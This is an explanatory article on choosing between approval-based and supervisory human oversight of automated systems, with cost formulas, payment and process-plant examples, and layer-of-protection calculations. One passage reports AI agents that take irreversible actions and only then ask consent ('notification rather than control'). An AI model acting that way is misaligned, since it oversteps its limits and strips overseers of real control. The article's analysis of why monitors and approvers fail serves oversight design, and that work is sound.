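# Choosing between approval and supervision in the human oversight of automated systems: risk tolerance, regulation and operational criticality

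## The two oversight models and the three factors that decide between them

Human oversight of an automated system is the work people do to keep the system's errors from causing harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. An organisation can arrange this work in two basic ways. It can require a person to approve each action before it takes effect, or it can let the system act while a person watches and can step in.

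Suppose a company uses software to pay its suppliers. The software reads each invoice, matches it to an order and prepares a bank transfer. Under the approval model, every transfer waits until a clerk checks it against the invoice and approves it, so if the clerk is ill on Friday, the suppliers are paid on Monday. Under the supervision model, the software sends the transfers itself while the clerk watches a list of them on a screen, with alerts for odd ones and a button that stops the run. The suppliers are then paid on time even if the clerk is away, but the software also pays any forged invoice that it wrongly matched to an order.

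In approval-based oversight, also called human-in-the-loop or management by consent, no action takes effect until a person has approved it. In supervisory oversight, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Engineers call this human-on-the-loop or management by exception, and Singapore's guidance calls it human-over-the-loop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue for AI applications, makes nearly the same distinction between applications that cannot complete any task without human confirmation (in the loop) and those that normally complete tasks alone (on the loop).

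The phrase "human in the loop" means different things in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action, and to machine learning, where the person may only be labelling data. Researchers also disagree about whether approval counts as oversight. Baum and Laux, whose taxonomy *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, hold that an approver is part of the process that produces the output, since there is no output without her. In their sense, only someone who stands outside that process and can correct it oversees it. Most of the literature calls both arrangements oversight, but the distinction matters in practice because a company that relies on an approver may also need somebody to check the approver.

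### Where the two models sit on the Sheridan and Verplank scale

The two models are usually placed on a ten-level scale that runs from full human control to full automation. The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and manipulators remotely. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the scale as guidance for designers. The table gives the middle and upper levels as summarised in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with the payment software as the example.

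| Level | What the computer does | In the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The software proposes a transfer and the clerk enters it at the bank herself |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the human approves | The clerk presses "approve" and the software sends the money |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time to veto, then executes | The software sends the money after 30 minutes unless the clerk stops it |
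| 7 | Executes, then necessarily informs the human | The transfer appears on the clerk's screen once it has gone |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The clerk learns of the transfer if she looks it up |
| 9 | Informs the human only if the computer decides to | The clerk hears about the transfers that the software flags |

Approval-based oversight is level 5. Supervisory oversight covers level 6, and also level 7 when the person can still stop or undo an action. Above level 7, a supervisor learns what the system did only if she asks or the software reports it.

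At levels 5 and 6, a clerk may see the same transfer on the same screen and have the same half hour to review it. If she doesn't respond, the system withholds the payment at level 5 but sends it at level 6, which is why the veto window separates approval from supervision. People may not respond because they are away, busy or unsure, or because the list is too long. Whatever the reason, the result is a late payment under approval and an unchecked payment under supervision. An organisation choosing between the models is largely choosing which of these mistakes it would rather make when its people don't respond.

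For example, if the software prepares 600 transfers an hour and the clerk needs one minute to check each, under approval she releases 60 an hour and the queue grows by 540 an hour. Under supervision, all 600 go out, but she has checked only a tenth of them. Lengthening the veto window to an hour doesn't increase that share, because transfers keep arriving at the same rate. Which outcome is worse depends on how much harm a delay or an error would cause.

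The name of an oversight arrangement may not match how it works. If an approval request expires after ten minutes and the software sends the money anyway, the system runs at level 6. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a system's real autonomy as higher than the policy states when approvals are only a formality. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent (software that carries out a task over several steps by itself) asks for consent after it has already done something irreversible.

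Critics have objected that a single scale from human to machine control is too simple. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The payment software can do the first three by itself and still wait for a clerk at the fourth. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* treats the level of automation and the level of human control as two separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both. The objection is fair, but the step from level 5 to level 6 still separates systems that wait for a person before acting from those that do not.

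### Designs that mix the two

Few organisations need to run every action under one model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software built around language models, lists approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation, in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal makes it stop and ask a human. It treats the degree of autonomy as a setting an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

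A threshold is the simplest way to combine the models. In a purchasing example from *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), routine reorders go through unattended, while a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's limit goes to the procurement director. She sees the terms, the evidence on the supplier and the reason for the referral, and can approve, reject or modify the contract. If the record of recent behaviour suggests growing risk, the software lowers the limit or requires human review of every newly discovered supplier.

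Setting the threshold is harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that irreversible actions, including purchases, should always require approval. It also recommends asking when an action affects outside parties, has a high cost, or is new to the agent, or when confidence is low. Applied literally in a payment department, the first rule would send every transfer to the clerk. Reversibility alone cannot sort actions that are all hard to reverse, so *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also considers impact, meaning the damage if the action is wrong. Rules first block actions that are never acceptable, then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The weakness is that no one reviews a dangerous action if the rules classify it as low-risk.

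Sampling covers part of that gap. If the clerk checks a random 2% of the transfers below the threshold, most errors will still get through, but the clerk can estimate how many do and judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

The mixture can also change over time. Nearly all interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected to move towards supervision as confidence grew. One from the energy industry spoke of seeing how to "incrementally release the human". These plans and expectations do not establish that any growth in confidence would be justified.

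### Risk tolerance, regulatory requirement and operational criticality

Three factors decide where an action falls, and different people set each of them.

Risk tolerance is the amount of loss or harm, by size and frequency, that an organisation's board has decided to accept from an activity. For supplier payments, a board might accept €50,000 a year in small misdirected transfers, but no single wrong transfer above €100,000. The annual limit leaves room for supervision of small payments, while the limit on single transfers is a reason to require approval of large ones. The board has to compare these limits with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards, including human review. Residual risk depends partly on the detection rate, the share of wrong or harmful actions that the reviewer or supervisor notices and stops. A board that assumes this person catches everything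 may exceed its tolerance without knowing it.

A regulatory requirement is a binding rule, set by a legislature or regulator, on who must decide or on what the system must do without waiting for anyone. The organisation cannot trade it off against cost. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* includes a defence company whose national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, and treats this as ruling out supervisory use however good the technology becomes. Other rules require supervision or automatic action.

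Operational criticality is how much depends on the function working without interruption, and how quickly harm follows if an action is wrong, late or missing. The staff who run the operation determine it, because they know what breaks when the system stops. Its three components are the time available, reversibility (how far people can undo the effects of an error after they find it) and the consequences of an interruption. Organisations often merge these into one rating of "high" or "low".

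Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, shows how the choice between a human and an automatic response depends on both the time available and the consequences of interrupting a process. She recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. An operator can stabilise a process that can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, she calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, heavily practised manual responses can give operators more time, provided that they train often on a realistic simulator.

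The components do not always favour the same model. For an invoice due in three weeks, they all favour approval, because there is plenty of time, the money is hard to recover, and a day's delay does almost no harm. An instant transfer that must arrive within ten seconds is just as hard to recover, which favours approval, but no clerk can consider it properly in that time. A payroll run on the last day of the month has hours to spare, but interrupting it would be very harmful, which is a reason to avoid a design in which one absent approver stops everyone's wages. Both the instant transfer and the payroll run could be rated "highly critical", but that single rating would not help in choosing a model for either.

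The law removes some options, the board's risk tolerance sets how much residual risk the remaining ones may leave, and criticality determines whether a person can act in time to keep the risk within that limit. Sometimes no option qualifies. For the fastest failures, Bainbridge says that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

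### How approvers and supervisors typically fail

Approvers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The clerk sees hundreds of proposed transfers, all matched by the software and nearly all correct, so pressing "approve" comes to feel like the normal way to finish the task. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a related problem, "approval fatigue", in which users get so many prompts that they click by reflex.

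The typical weakness of supervisors is the vigilance decrement, a decline in the ability to notice rare events the longer a person monitors. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In the same year, Bainbridge explained why such jobs go badly. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. The operator's skills fade from lack of use, yet she must take over when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest. She must also watch a system that the company installed because it does the job better than she can, and she can't check its decisions as fast as it makes them. Citing vigilance studies from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that effective visual attention to a source on which little happens lasts about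 half an hour at most. She concluded that monitoring must rely on alarms, but asked who would notice when the alarm failed.

She argues from other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and calls such monitoring "impossible", which is a stronger claim than a measured decline would support. Her reasoning applies to other settings more safely than the half-hour figure does. Both weaknesses can also affect either role. A supervisor who trusts the alerts completely shows automation bias, and an approver checking the three-hundredth correct transfer is also looking for a rare event.

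A firmer difference between the roles is that supervision requires more things to go right. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. They add that the overseer must be able to intervene and that the intervention must be feasible at that moment. With a forged invoice, the changed account number must be on the screen, and the clerk must see it and suspect fraud rather than assume that the supplier has a new bank. She also needs the authority to stop the payment. A supervisor must do so before the bank completes the transfer, but an approver has no such deadline because the payment isn't sent until she approves it.

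An organisation therefore has to test the two roles differently. For approvers, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* measures how long they take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch deliberately wrong ones, which testers insert and then block before they can cause harm. For supervisors, it measures whether the handover alert fired correctly, how long the person took to acknowledge it and to gain competent control, and what the system did in the meantime.

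### What kinds of evidence bear on the choice

Gaube and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight of AI. There are several kinds of evidence on the choice between the models, and each helps with a different question. An organisation can use decision theory to work out which model has the lower expected loss, but it must supply its own figures for errors, delays and detection. Engineers in process plants and nuclear power calculate how often a safeguard will fail and how far a human response can be relied on. Designers can use these calculations to determine whether a person can be the safeguard at all. Official guidance records what authorities recommend and legal texts set out what is compulsory, but neither is evidence that these arrangements work.

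Finding out how well approval and supervision work requires observation. Experiments measure what approvers and supervisors catch when the researcher knows which actions are wrong, but they usually use simplified tasks. Records of deployed systems show how often people approve, reject or interrupt in real work, though a high approval rate can mean either a good system or an inattentive approver. Surveys show what organisations believe, or are willing to report, about their own practice. Accident reports reconstruct, often minute by minute, how a particular arrangement failed, but they cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody investigates the cases in which a person caught the error.

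## The expected cost of approving each action and of supervising

Expected cost is the average cost of a choice over many repetitions. To compare approval with supervision, an organisation adds up, for each, the losses the person fails to prevent, the cost of that person's work, and the cost of delaying the action.

### The formulas and a worked example

Each payment by the supplier-payment software has a probability p of being harmful, for instance because the invoice is forged. A harmful payment causes a loss L if nobody stops it, so the average loss per payment without oversight is pL.

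Under approval, the clerk's detection rate is dA, which leaves a loss of pL(1 − dA). Her work costs cA per payment. Holding the payment until she reaches it costs w, perhaps because the company misses a discount for paying early.

Cost of approval = pL(1 − dA) + cA + w

Under supervision the bank sends the money at once, so the expected cost does not include w. The supervisor notices a share dS of the harmful payments, but by then the bank may be able to recover only part of the money. Let r be the share of the loss that her intervention prevents, and cS the cost of her work per payment.

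Cost of supervision = pL(1 − r·dS) + cS

The term r measures how reversible an action is. With a 30-minute veto window, r is close to 1 for anything the supervisor spots in time. For an instant transfer to a fraudster's account, r is close to 0, so the supervisor's alertness barely reduces the loss.

In an invented example, one payment in 500 is harmful (p = 0.002) and each harmful payment loses £20,000, so the average loss without oversight is £40 per payment. An approver catches 60% of harmful payments, and each payment costs £2 to review and £1 in delay. A supervisor catches 50% of harmful payments, recovers 40% of the money from those she catches, and costs 5p per payment. The expected total cost per payment is £19 with approval (£16 in remaining losses plus £3 for review and delay) and £32.05 with supervision (£32 in remaining losses plus 5p for the supervisor's work).

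Approval is 60 times as expensive to run, but it prevents £24 of loss per payment where supervision prevents £8. In general, approval is cheaper when the extra loss it prevents exceeds its extra running cost:

pL(dA − r·dS) > cA + w − cS

In the example, that is £16 against £2.95. The table shows how much each figure would have to change, with the others held constant, for supervision to become cheaper.

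| Quantity | Value in the example | When supervision becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, p | 0.2% | Below about 0.037%, or one payment in 2,700 |
| Loss, L | £20,000 | Below about £3,690 |
| Approver's detection rate, dA | 60% | Below about 27% |
| Cost of the approver's work, cA | £2 | Above about £15 |
| Cost of delay, w | £1 | Above about £14 |
| Supervisor's detection rate, dS | 50% | Never: even at 100%, supervision costs £24.05 |
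| Share of the loss still preventable, r | 40% | Never: even at 100%, supervision costs £20.05 |

Supervision can become the cheaper choice here only if both monitoring and recovery improve. For example, if the supervisor catches 70% and the company recovers 80% of the money in those cases, supervision costs £17.65.

The row for L also suggests a threshold. If small and large payments are equally likely to be harmful, the company should supervise those under £3,690 and require approval for the rest. The assumption of equal likelihood is doubtful for fraud, because a forger who learns the limit can send several invoices below it.

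### How criticality, risk tolerance and law enter the calculation

Operational criticality raises w when other work is waiting for the action, lowers r when harm spreads faster than anyone can respond, and raises L when a wrong action can halt the operation.

The cost of delay is rarely constant. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that need answers from a busy person, adds a cost for each period the agent waits. If the person is available in a given period with probability a, the average wait is 1/a periods, so a request to a clerk who is free one hour in ten waits ten hours on average. Queues also lengthen the wait. If 600 transfers arrive each hour and a clerk can check 60, a payment that joins the queue after about an hour and a half waits 14 hours. With a delay cost of £1 an hour, supervision is cheaper from that point on.

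Risk tolerance limits the residual loss, regardless of what the oversight costs to run. Suppose the board will accept an average residual loss of at most £10 per payment. Approval leaves £16 and supervision £32, so neither meets the limit, even though approval is cheaper. The board therefore has to change the activity. If it caps payments at £12,500 and requires approval, the residual loss falls to £10. Supervision would meet the limit only if payments were capped at £6,250.

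For larger payments, the company could add a second approver. If she also catches 60%, independently of the first, the residual loss on a £20,000 payment falls from £16 to £6.40. The saving depends on whether the two approvers really are independent.

Where a law requires a human decision before an action, the company can use the formulas only to choose among lawful arrangements, such as how many payments to give each approver. It should not simply add the expected fine to L, because the law forbids skipping that decision even if the company is willing to pay the fine.

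### Wrongly rejected actions

The formulas so far leave out the cost of stopping harmless payments. Let fA be the share of harmless payments that the approver rejects, and k the cost of each such mistake. This adds (1 − p)·fA·k to the expected cost of approval, and supervision has a matching term for harmless payments that the supervisor stops.

Because 998 payments in 1,000 are harmless, even a low rate of wrong rejections can be expensive. If the approver rejects 1% of harmless payments and each mistake costs £50 to put right, this adds only about 50p per payment. But if a wrong rejection costs £500 because the supplier suspends deliveries, an error rate of 2.6% cancels approval's advantage, ignoring the cost of the supervisor's own needless stops.

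Review can also make results worse. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental classifier was right 92.7% of the time by itself. When researchers passed its uncertain cases to a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. With a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%. Review cost slightly more than full automation when missed cases had a low cost, and 78.4% less when a miss cost 20 times as much.

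Reviewers can also notice an error and fail to correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the American food assistance programme, and assumes that one in five of the AI's warnings is false. It varies the chance that a reviewer successfully corrects a real error, because failed corrections also use up review time. Where AI warnings supplemented ordinary review, failed corrections did more damage than missed warnings, since a case with a warning got no second check. In the payment formula, dA therefore has to include both noticing and correcting an error. A clerk who notices 75% of forged invoices and handles 80% of those correctly has a detection rate of 60%.

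An organisation can record these outcomes separately. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, distinguishes errors the reviewer corrects, errors she accepts, correct outputs she needlessly changes, and unclear cases she passes on. Similarly, *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests an AI supervisor that watches another AI system and may intervene once. The supervisor loses marks for letting a mistake through and for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded.

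### Published theory on acting, asking and waiting

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a general criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion uses the probability that a failure occurs, the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones.

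How often failures occur can decide which option is cheaper. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chemical plant has a failure in one batch in 10,000. A missed failure costs £1 million and a needless shutdown £20,000. An automatic system misses 1% of failures and shuts down 0.1% of normal batches. An operator misses 20% of failures but shuts down only 0.01% of normal batches. The automatic system then costs about £21 per batch and the operator about £22. If failures are twice as common, the automatic system costs £22 and the operator £42. If they are half as common, the automatic system costs £20.50 and the operator £12. The operator is cheaper in that case, despite missing 20 times as many failures, because false alarms account for £20 of the automatic system's cost.

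Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied probabilities to a case in which the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the driver does nothing, and the car's computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, correctly detects that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking needs only the first two. Using invented figures, if the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and is right about the driver 99% of the time, and the driver responds to 70% of warnings, the warning prevents about 66% of accidents and automatic braking about 94%.

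False activations are equally common in both designs, but they are more dangerous with automatic braking. Sudden braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision, while a false warning mostly annoys the driver and reduces their trust in the system. Giving the computer more time to assess the situation would reduce false activations but leave the driver less time to respond to a warning. The model assumes that the computer's two assessments fail independently.

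Sometimes the human has almost no time to act. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an engine failure during takeoff, when pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and start braking. If the design added an approval step in such a case, the approval would come too late to be useful, even with a low w.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), added the option of asking. His system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open her calendar, ask her first or do nothing. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a score for how good it is, and compared expected utilities:

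Utility of acting = P(wanted) × u(act, wanted) + P(not wanted) × u(act, not wanted)

The utilities of asking and of doing nothing follow the same pattern. Asking is usually a little worse than acting when the user wants the service, and much better when she doesn't. The system should therefore do nothing when its confidence that she wants the service is below a lower threshold, act when it is above an upper one, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted interruption is worse, so the system needs to be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold for acting falls.

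The same reasoning applies to the payment software if it can estimate the chance that a particular payment is harmful. Suppose a review costs £3, the clerk never makes a mistake, and wrongly blocking a good payment costs £50. The software should send a £20,000 payment without asking the clerk only if the chance of harm is below 0.015%, and block it without asking only if the chance is above 94%. Asking is the cheapest choice across the wide range between them because the review costs so little compared with the possible loss.

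Horvitz also pointed out that people may set such thresholds directly, without working out utilities, but that the thresholds they choose still imply utilities. A company that refers £20,000 payments to its clerk only when the chance of harm exceeds 1% behaves as if each review cost £200.

Later work has kept this structure. In *CATWAY* (2026), a robot executes an instruction, asks about it or refuses. With the costs in the paper's main example, the robot executes without asking only if the instruction is more than 18 times as likely to be clear as to be unsafe, and other kinds of doubt raise this threshold. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) shows that the decision to ask depends strongly on the cost of asking. When asking costs 1 unit, a robot should ask unless its diagnosis of a fault is at least 82% likely to be right. At 6 units the threshold falls to 24%, and at 10 units the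 robot should never ask.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the standard cost-loss rule, under which an organisation should review an answer exactly when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. The payment model reduces to this rule if the approver catches every harmful payment and no money can be recovered afterwards. In the example, the rule recommends approval when more than one payment in about 6,800 is harmful. But the approver misses 40% of harmful payments and the supervisor recovers some of the money, so the break-even point is one in 2,700. Between these two rates, the simple rule would have the company pay for reviews that cost more than they save.

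### Several criteria instead of one cost

All these methods require someone to express every consequence on a single scale, which is awkward when the consequences include staff workload or unfair treatment. Inagaki reports a simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale during an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6, with its veto window, gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. Choosing between them requires deciding how much extra workload a faster response justifies.

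Multi-criteria decision analysis scores each option on several criteria and weights the scores. *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025), from the University of Haifa, proposes combining it with an ontology (a structured description of concepts and how they relate) to determine when human intervention does the most good. The paper describes work in progress and calls for the methods to be evaluated in the field.

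The weights can decide the result. Suppose approval scores 8 for safety and 3 for speed, while supervision scores 5 and 9. If safety counts for 70% of the total, approval wins by 6.5 to 6.2. If it counts for 60%, supervision wins by 6.6 to 6.0. A weighted total also lets a very good speed score offset a dangerously low safety score. Lonkar avoids this in document recognition by setting separate limits on critical errors, such as wrong amounts, which no overall score can offset. The board's ceiling on residual loss is the same kind of limit.

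### Rare catastrophes, volume and correlated errors

The average loss per payment can be small even when a single loss would bankrupt the company. Suppose that each payment also carries a one in ten million chance that an intruder has taken over the software and will cause a £20 million loss. This adds only £2 to the expected loss per payment, but a company that makes a million payments a year has nearly a 10% chance of such a loss each year. If it has £5 million in reserves, it cannot count on surviving long enough for better years to offset the loss.

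Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss decision criteria other than expected value. One practical way to guard against catastrophes is to add a fixed limit that applies regardless of the expected cost, like the spending limit on agents in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

Costs per action also leave out changes in volume. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications an agency reviews while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because later actions build on earlier errors. This effect can make it cheapest to review only some actions. Otherwise, the cheapest choice under the paper's cost formula is to review everything or nothing. In an example where the basic harm per action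 is a third of the cost of review, the total cost is lowest when the organisation reviews about a fifth of actions. These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes perfect review.

The payment formulas also assume that one detection rate applies to every harmful payment. Suppose instead that half of the harmful payments involve crude forgeries, of which the approver catches 95%, and half involve convincing ones, of which she catches 25%. She still catches 60% on average, and the residual loss is still £16. But adding a second approver now helps much less, because both tend to miss the convincing forgeries. The residual loss with two approvers is £11.30 instead of £6.40, so it exceeds the board's £10 ceiling.

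Better software can also reduce losses less than expected. If a new version blocks all the crude forgeries, the number of harmful payments halves, but the loss that remains under approval falls only from £16 to £15, because the approver was already catching nearly all of those forgeries.

This pattern is well known from software engineering. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that teams working independently still made correlated mistakes, and Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. It argues that a person and an AI model probably differ more in how they fail than two models do, because they learn by different processes, but that anyone who relies on this difference has to measure it. The way a review is organised can easily destroy the reviewer's independence from the software, for example when a clerk sees the software's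 verdict before she looks at the invoice.

### Detection rates that change, and values that nobody has measured

A detection rate also depends on how much work the organisation gives the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. The test used 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, most of them deliberately difficult. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. By about the 62nd review, this reviewer's reliability has fallen to 27%, the level at which approval stops being worthwhile in the payment example.

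Turan chose the shape of the decline without fitting it to data on real people, so the result shows what fatigue could do but doesn't measure its actual effect. Any model in which reviewers tire steeply enough will favour reviewing only some actions. Still, the result exposes a real error in the usual calculation, which measures a fresh approver's detection rate and assumes it will hold when she has ten times the work.

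The chance of harm also affects detection. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and cites Bastani and Cachon's analysis, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. A company that lowers p in the formula therefore can't assume that dA, dS and the cost of oversight will stay the same.

Many organisations know none of these values. Inagaki quotes Sheridan as saying that the data needed to compare people with machines depend on context and are "mostly unavailable". The values are even harder to estimate for AI agents because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, developers build them for flexible use and cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. Lonkar stresses that the upper bound on the risk stays above zero even after a test with no errors. If a company finds no harmful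 payments among 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is above the rate in the example. To show that p is below the break-even point of 0.037%, the company would need about 8,100 payments without a harmful one, and more if many involve the same suppliers.

The approver's detection rate is easier to measure, because testers can deliberately insert errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such tests, together with a maximum workload for each reviewer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also calls for explicit tests of reviewers' power to stop a decision, because a record that someone reviewed it may be little evidence of that power.

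The company can use the break-even points to decide which test to pay for. If it knows only that between 0.1% and 1% of payments are harmful, approval is cheaper across the whole range, and a more precise figure would not change the choice. If it knows only that the approver catches between 20% and 80% of harmful payments, either model could be cheaper, and measuring her rate could settle the choice. Suppose the company inserts 50 forged invoices and she catches 30. Her true rate is then probably between 46% and 72%, well above the 27% needed for approval to be cheaper. This estimate holds only if the test forgeries are as convincing as real ones and she checks them under her normal workload.

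## Risk calculations in process plants and nuclear power

The payment company compared the average cost of each arrangement. In process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, and in nuclear power stations, engineers usually start by setting a limit on how often an accident of a given severity may happen. They then calculate whether the safeguards, including the people, keep accidents within that limit.

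### Layer of protection analysis and safety integrity levels

Engineers in process plants usually calculate risk with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). For each accident scenario, they estimate how many times a year the event that starts it (the initiating event) will occur, then multiply this by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. They compare the result, the expected number of accidents a year, with the number the company tolerates.

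In an invented example, the cooling of a chemical reactor fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and the vessel will burst if nothing stops the pressure rising. An alarm prompts an operator to shut off the feed, and she fails to do so 1 time in 10. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve should open, but it fails 1 time in 100.

Accidents a year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Relying on the operator results in 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. A company that tolerates this rate needs no further protection. One that tolerates only 0.00001 accidents a year must add an automatic trip, which closes the feed valve when the pressure passes a set point. If the trip fails 1 time in 20, the rate falls to 0.000005 accidents a year.

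The trip has this effect only if it doesn't wait for the operator. If she had to approve it first, the feed would keep flowing whenever either she or the trip failed, which would happen 14.5% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). Without that requirement, the feed keeps flowing only when both fail, which happens 0.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.05). Requiring approval would make accidents 29 times as frequent.

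| Safeguards | Accidents a year | Within a limit of 0.0001? | Within a limit of 0.00001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and relief valve | 0.0001 | Yes | No |
| Operator, relief valve and automatic trip | 0.000005 | Yes | Yes |
| Relief valve and automatic trip, no operator | 0.00005 | Yes | No |
| Relief valve and a trip that needs the operator's approval | 0.000145 | No | No |

Two international standards cover the reliability of such trips, IEC 61508 for electrical and electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. They sort automatic safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Among functions that a plant rarely needs, a SIL 1 function fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

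The SIL a company's trip needs depends on how much risk the other safeguards leave. In the example, they leave ten times the risk the stricter company tolerates, so its trip may fail at most 1 time in 10. The trip that fails 1 time in 20 is a SIL 1 function. According to *LOPA and Human Factors*, a paper from a process-safety consultancy, some companies give operators no credit for reducing risk, partly because human error rates are hard to measure on site. Such a company would need a trip that fails at most 1 time in 100, which is where SIL 2 begins. When the operator is part of the safety function, engineers use human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability of human error, to verify the function's SIL (Kosmowski, 2009).

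Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. *LOPA and Human Factors* requires each protection layer to be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, able to stop the accident, well maintained, and proven to achieve the failure rate the analysis assumes. Analysts do not always check these conditions. *LOPA: Friend or Foe*, a paper in a chemical engineering symposium series, warns that the method looks simple enough for anyone to use and can give "a false sense of security". The calculation also ignores needless shutdowns, so analysts have to account for them through a cost comparison.

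### Why operators get limited credit

In LOPA, one credit is a tenfold reduction in risk. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for judging whether an operator's response to an alarm deserves one credit, meaning a failure probability of 0.1. The tool can indicate that slightly more credit may be possible, but it does not cover claims of two credits. Guidance from Purdue University advises analysts not to take credit for the operator more than once in a scenario.

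The cap matters because a company can easily assume a lower probability of failure for its operator. If the company in the example assumed that its operator failed only 1 time in 100, the calculation would give 0.00001 accidents a year, and the company could meet the stricter limit without buying a trip.

There are two good reasons to doubt such a claim. The operator's response depends on a sensor, an alarm and a valve, and if these fail 1 time in 20 between them, the response will fail at least that often, however good the operator is. It is also misleading to count one operator's responses to two alarms as independent safeguards, because someone who misunderstands the first alarm may misunderstand the second for the same reason. If each response is credited with a failure probability of 0.1, the probability that both fail would appear to be 0.01. But if half of the operators who miss the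 first alarm also miss the second, it is actually 0.05.

A low error rate is also hard to prove. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) recommends measuring it directly, through drills, simulations and tests. A plant needs 29 drills in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that operators fail no more than 1 time in 10, and 299 to show that they fail no more than 1 time in 100. If it drills each of four shifts every three months, 29 drills would take almost two years and 299 would take almost 19. Even then, the operators may do better in a drill they expect than in an emergency.

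The Purdue guidance sets conditions for even a single credit. It requires an alarm that alerts the operator, not just a reading on a display, in a place where someone is always present. The operator needs a procedure, training and about 20 minutes before the hazard develops. The training doesn't count as a separate safeguard. The operator also can't rely on the control loop whose failure started the problem.

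The 20 minutes have to cover recognising the alarm, deciding what to do and doing it. An operator who needs three minutes to recognise the alarm, seven to diagnose the fault and twelve to reach a valve at the far end of the site is too late. She must also be physically able to turn the valve, and *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* adds that she must not be in danger when she has finished.

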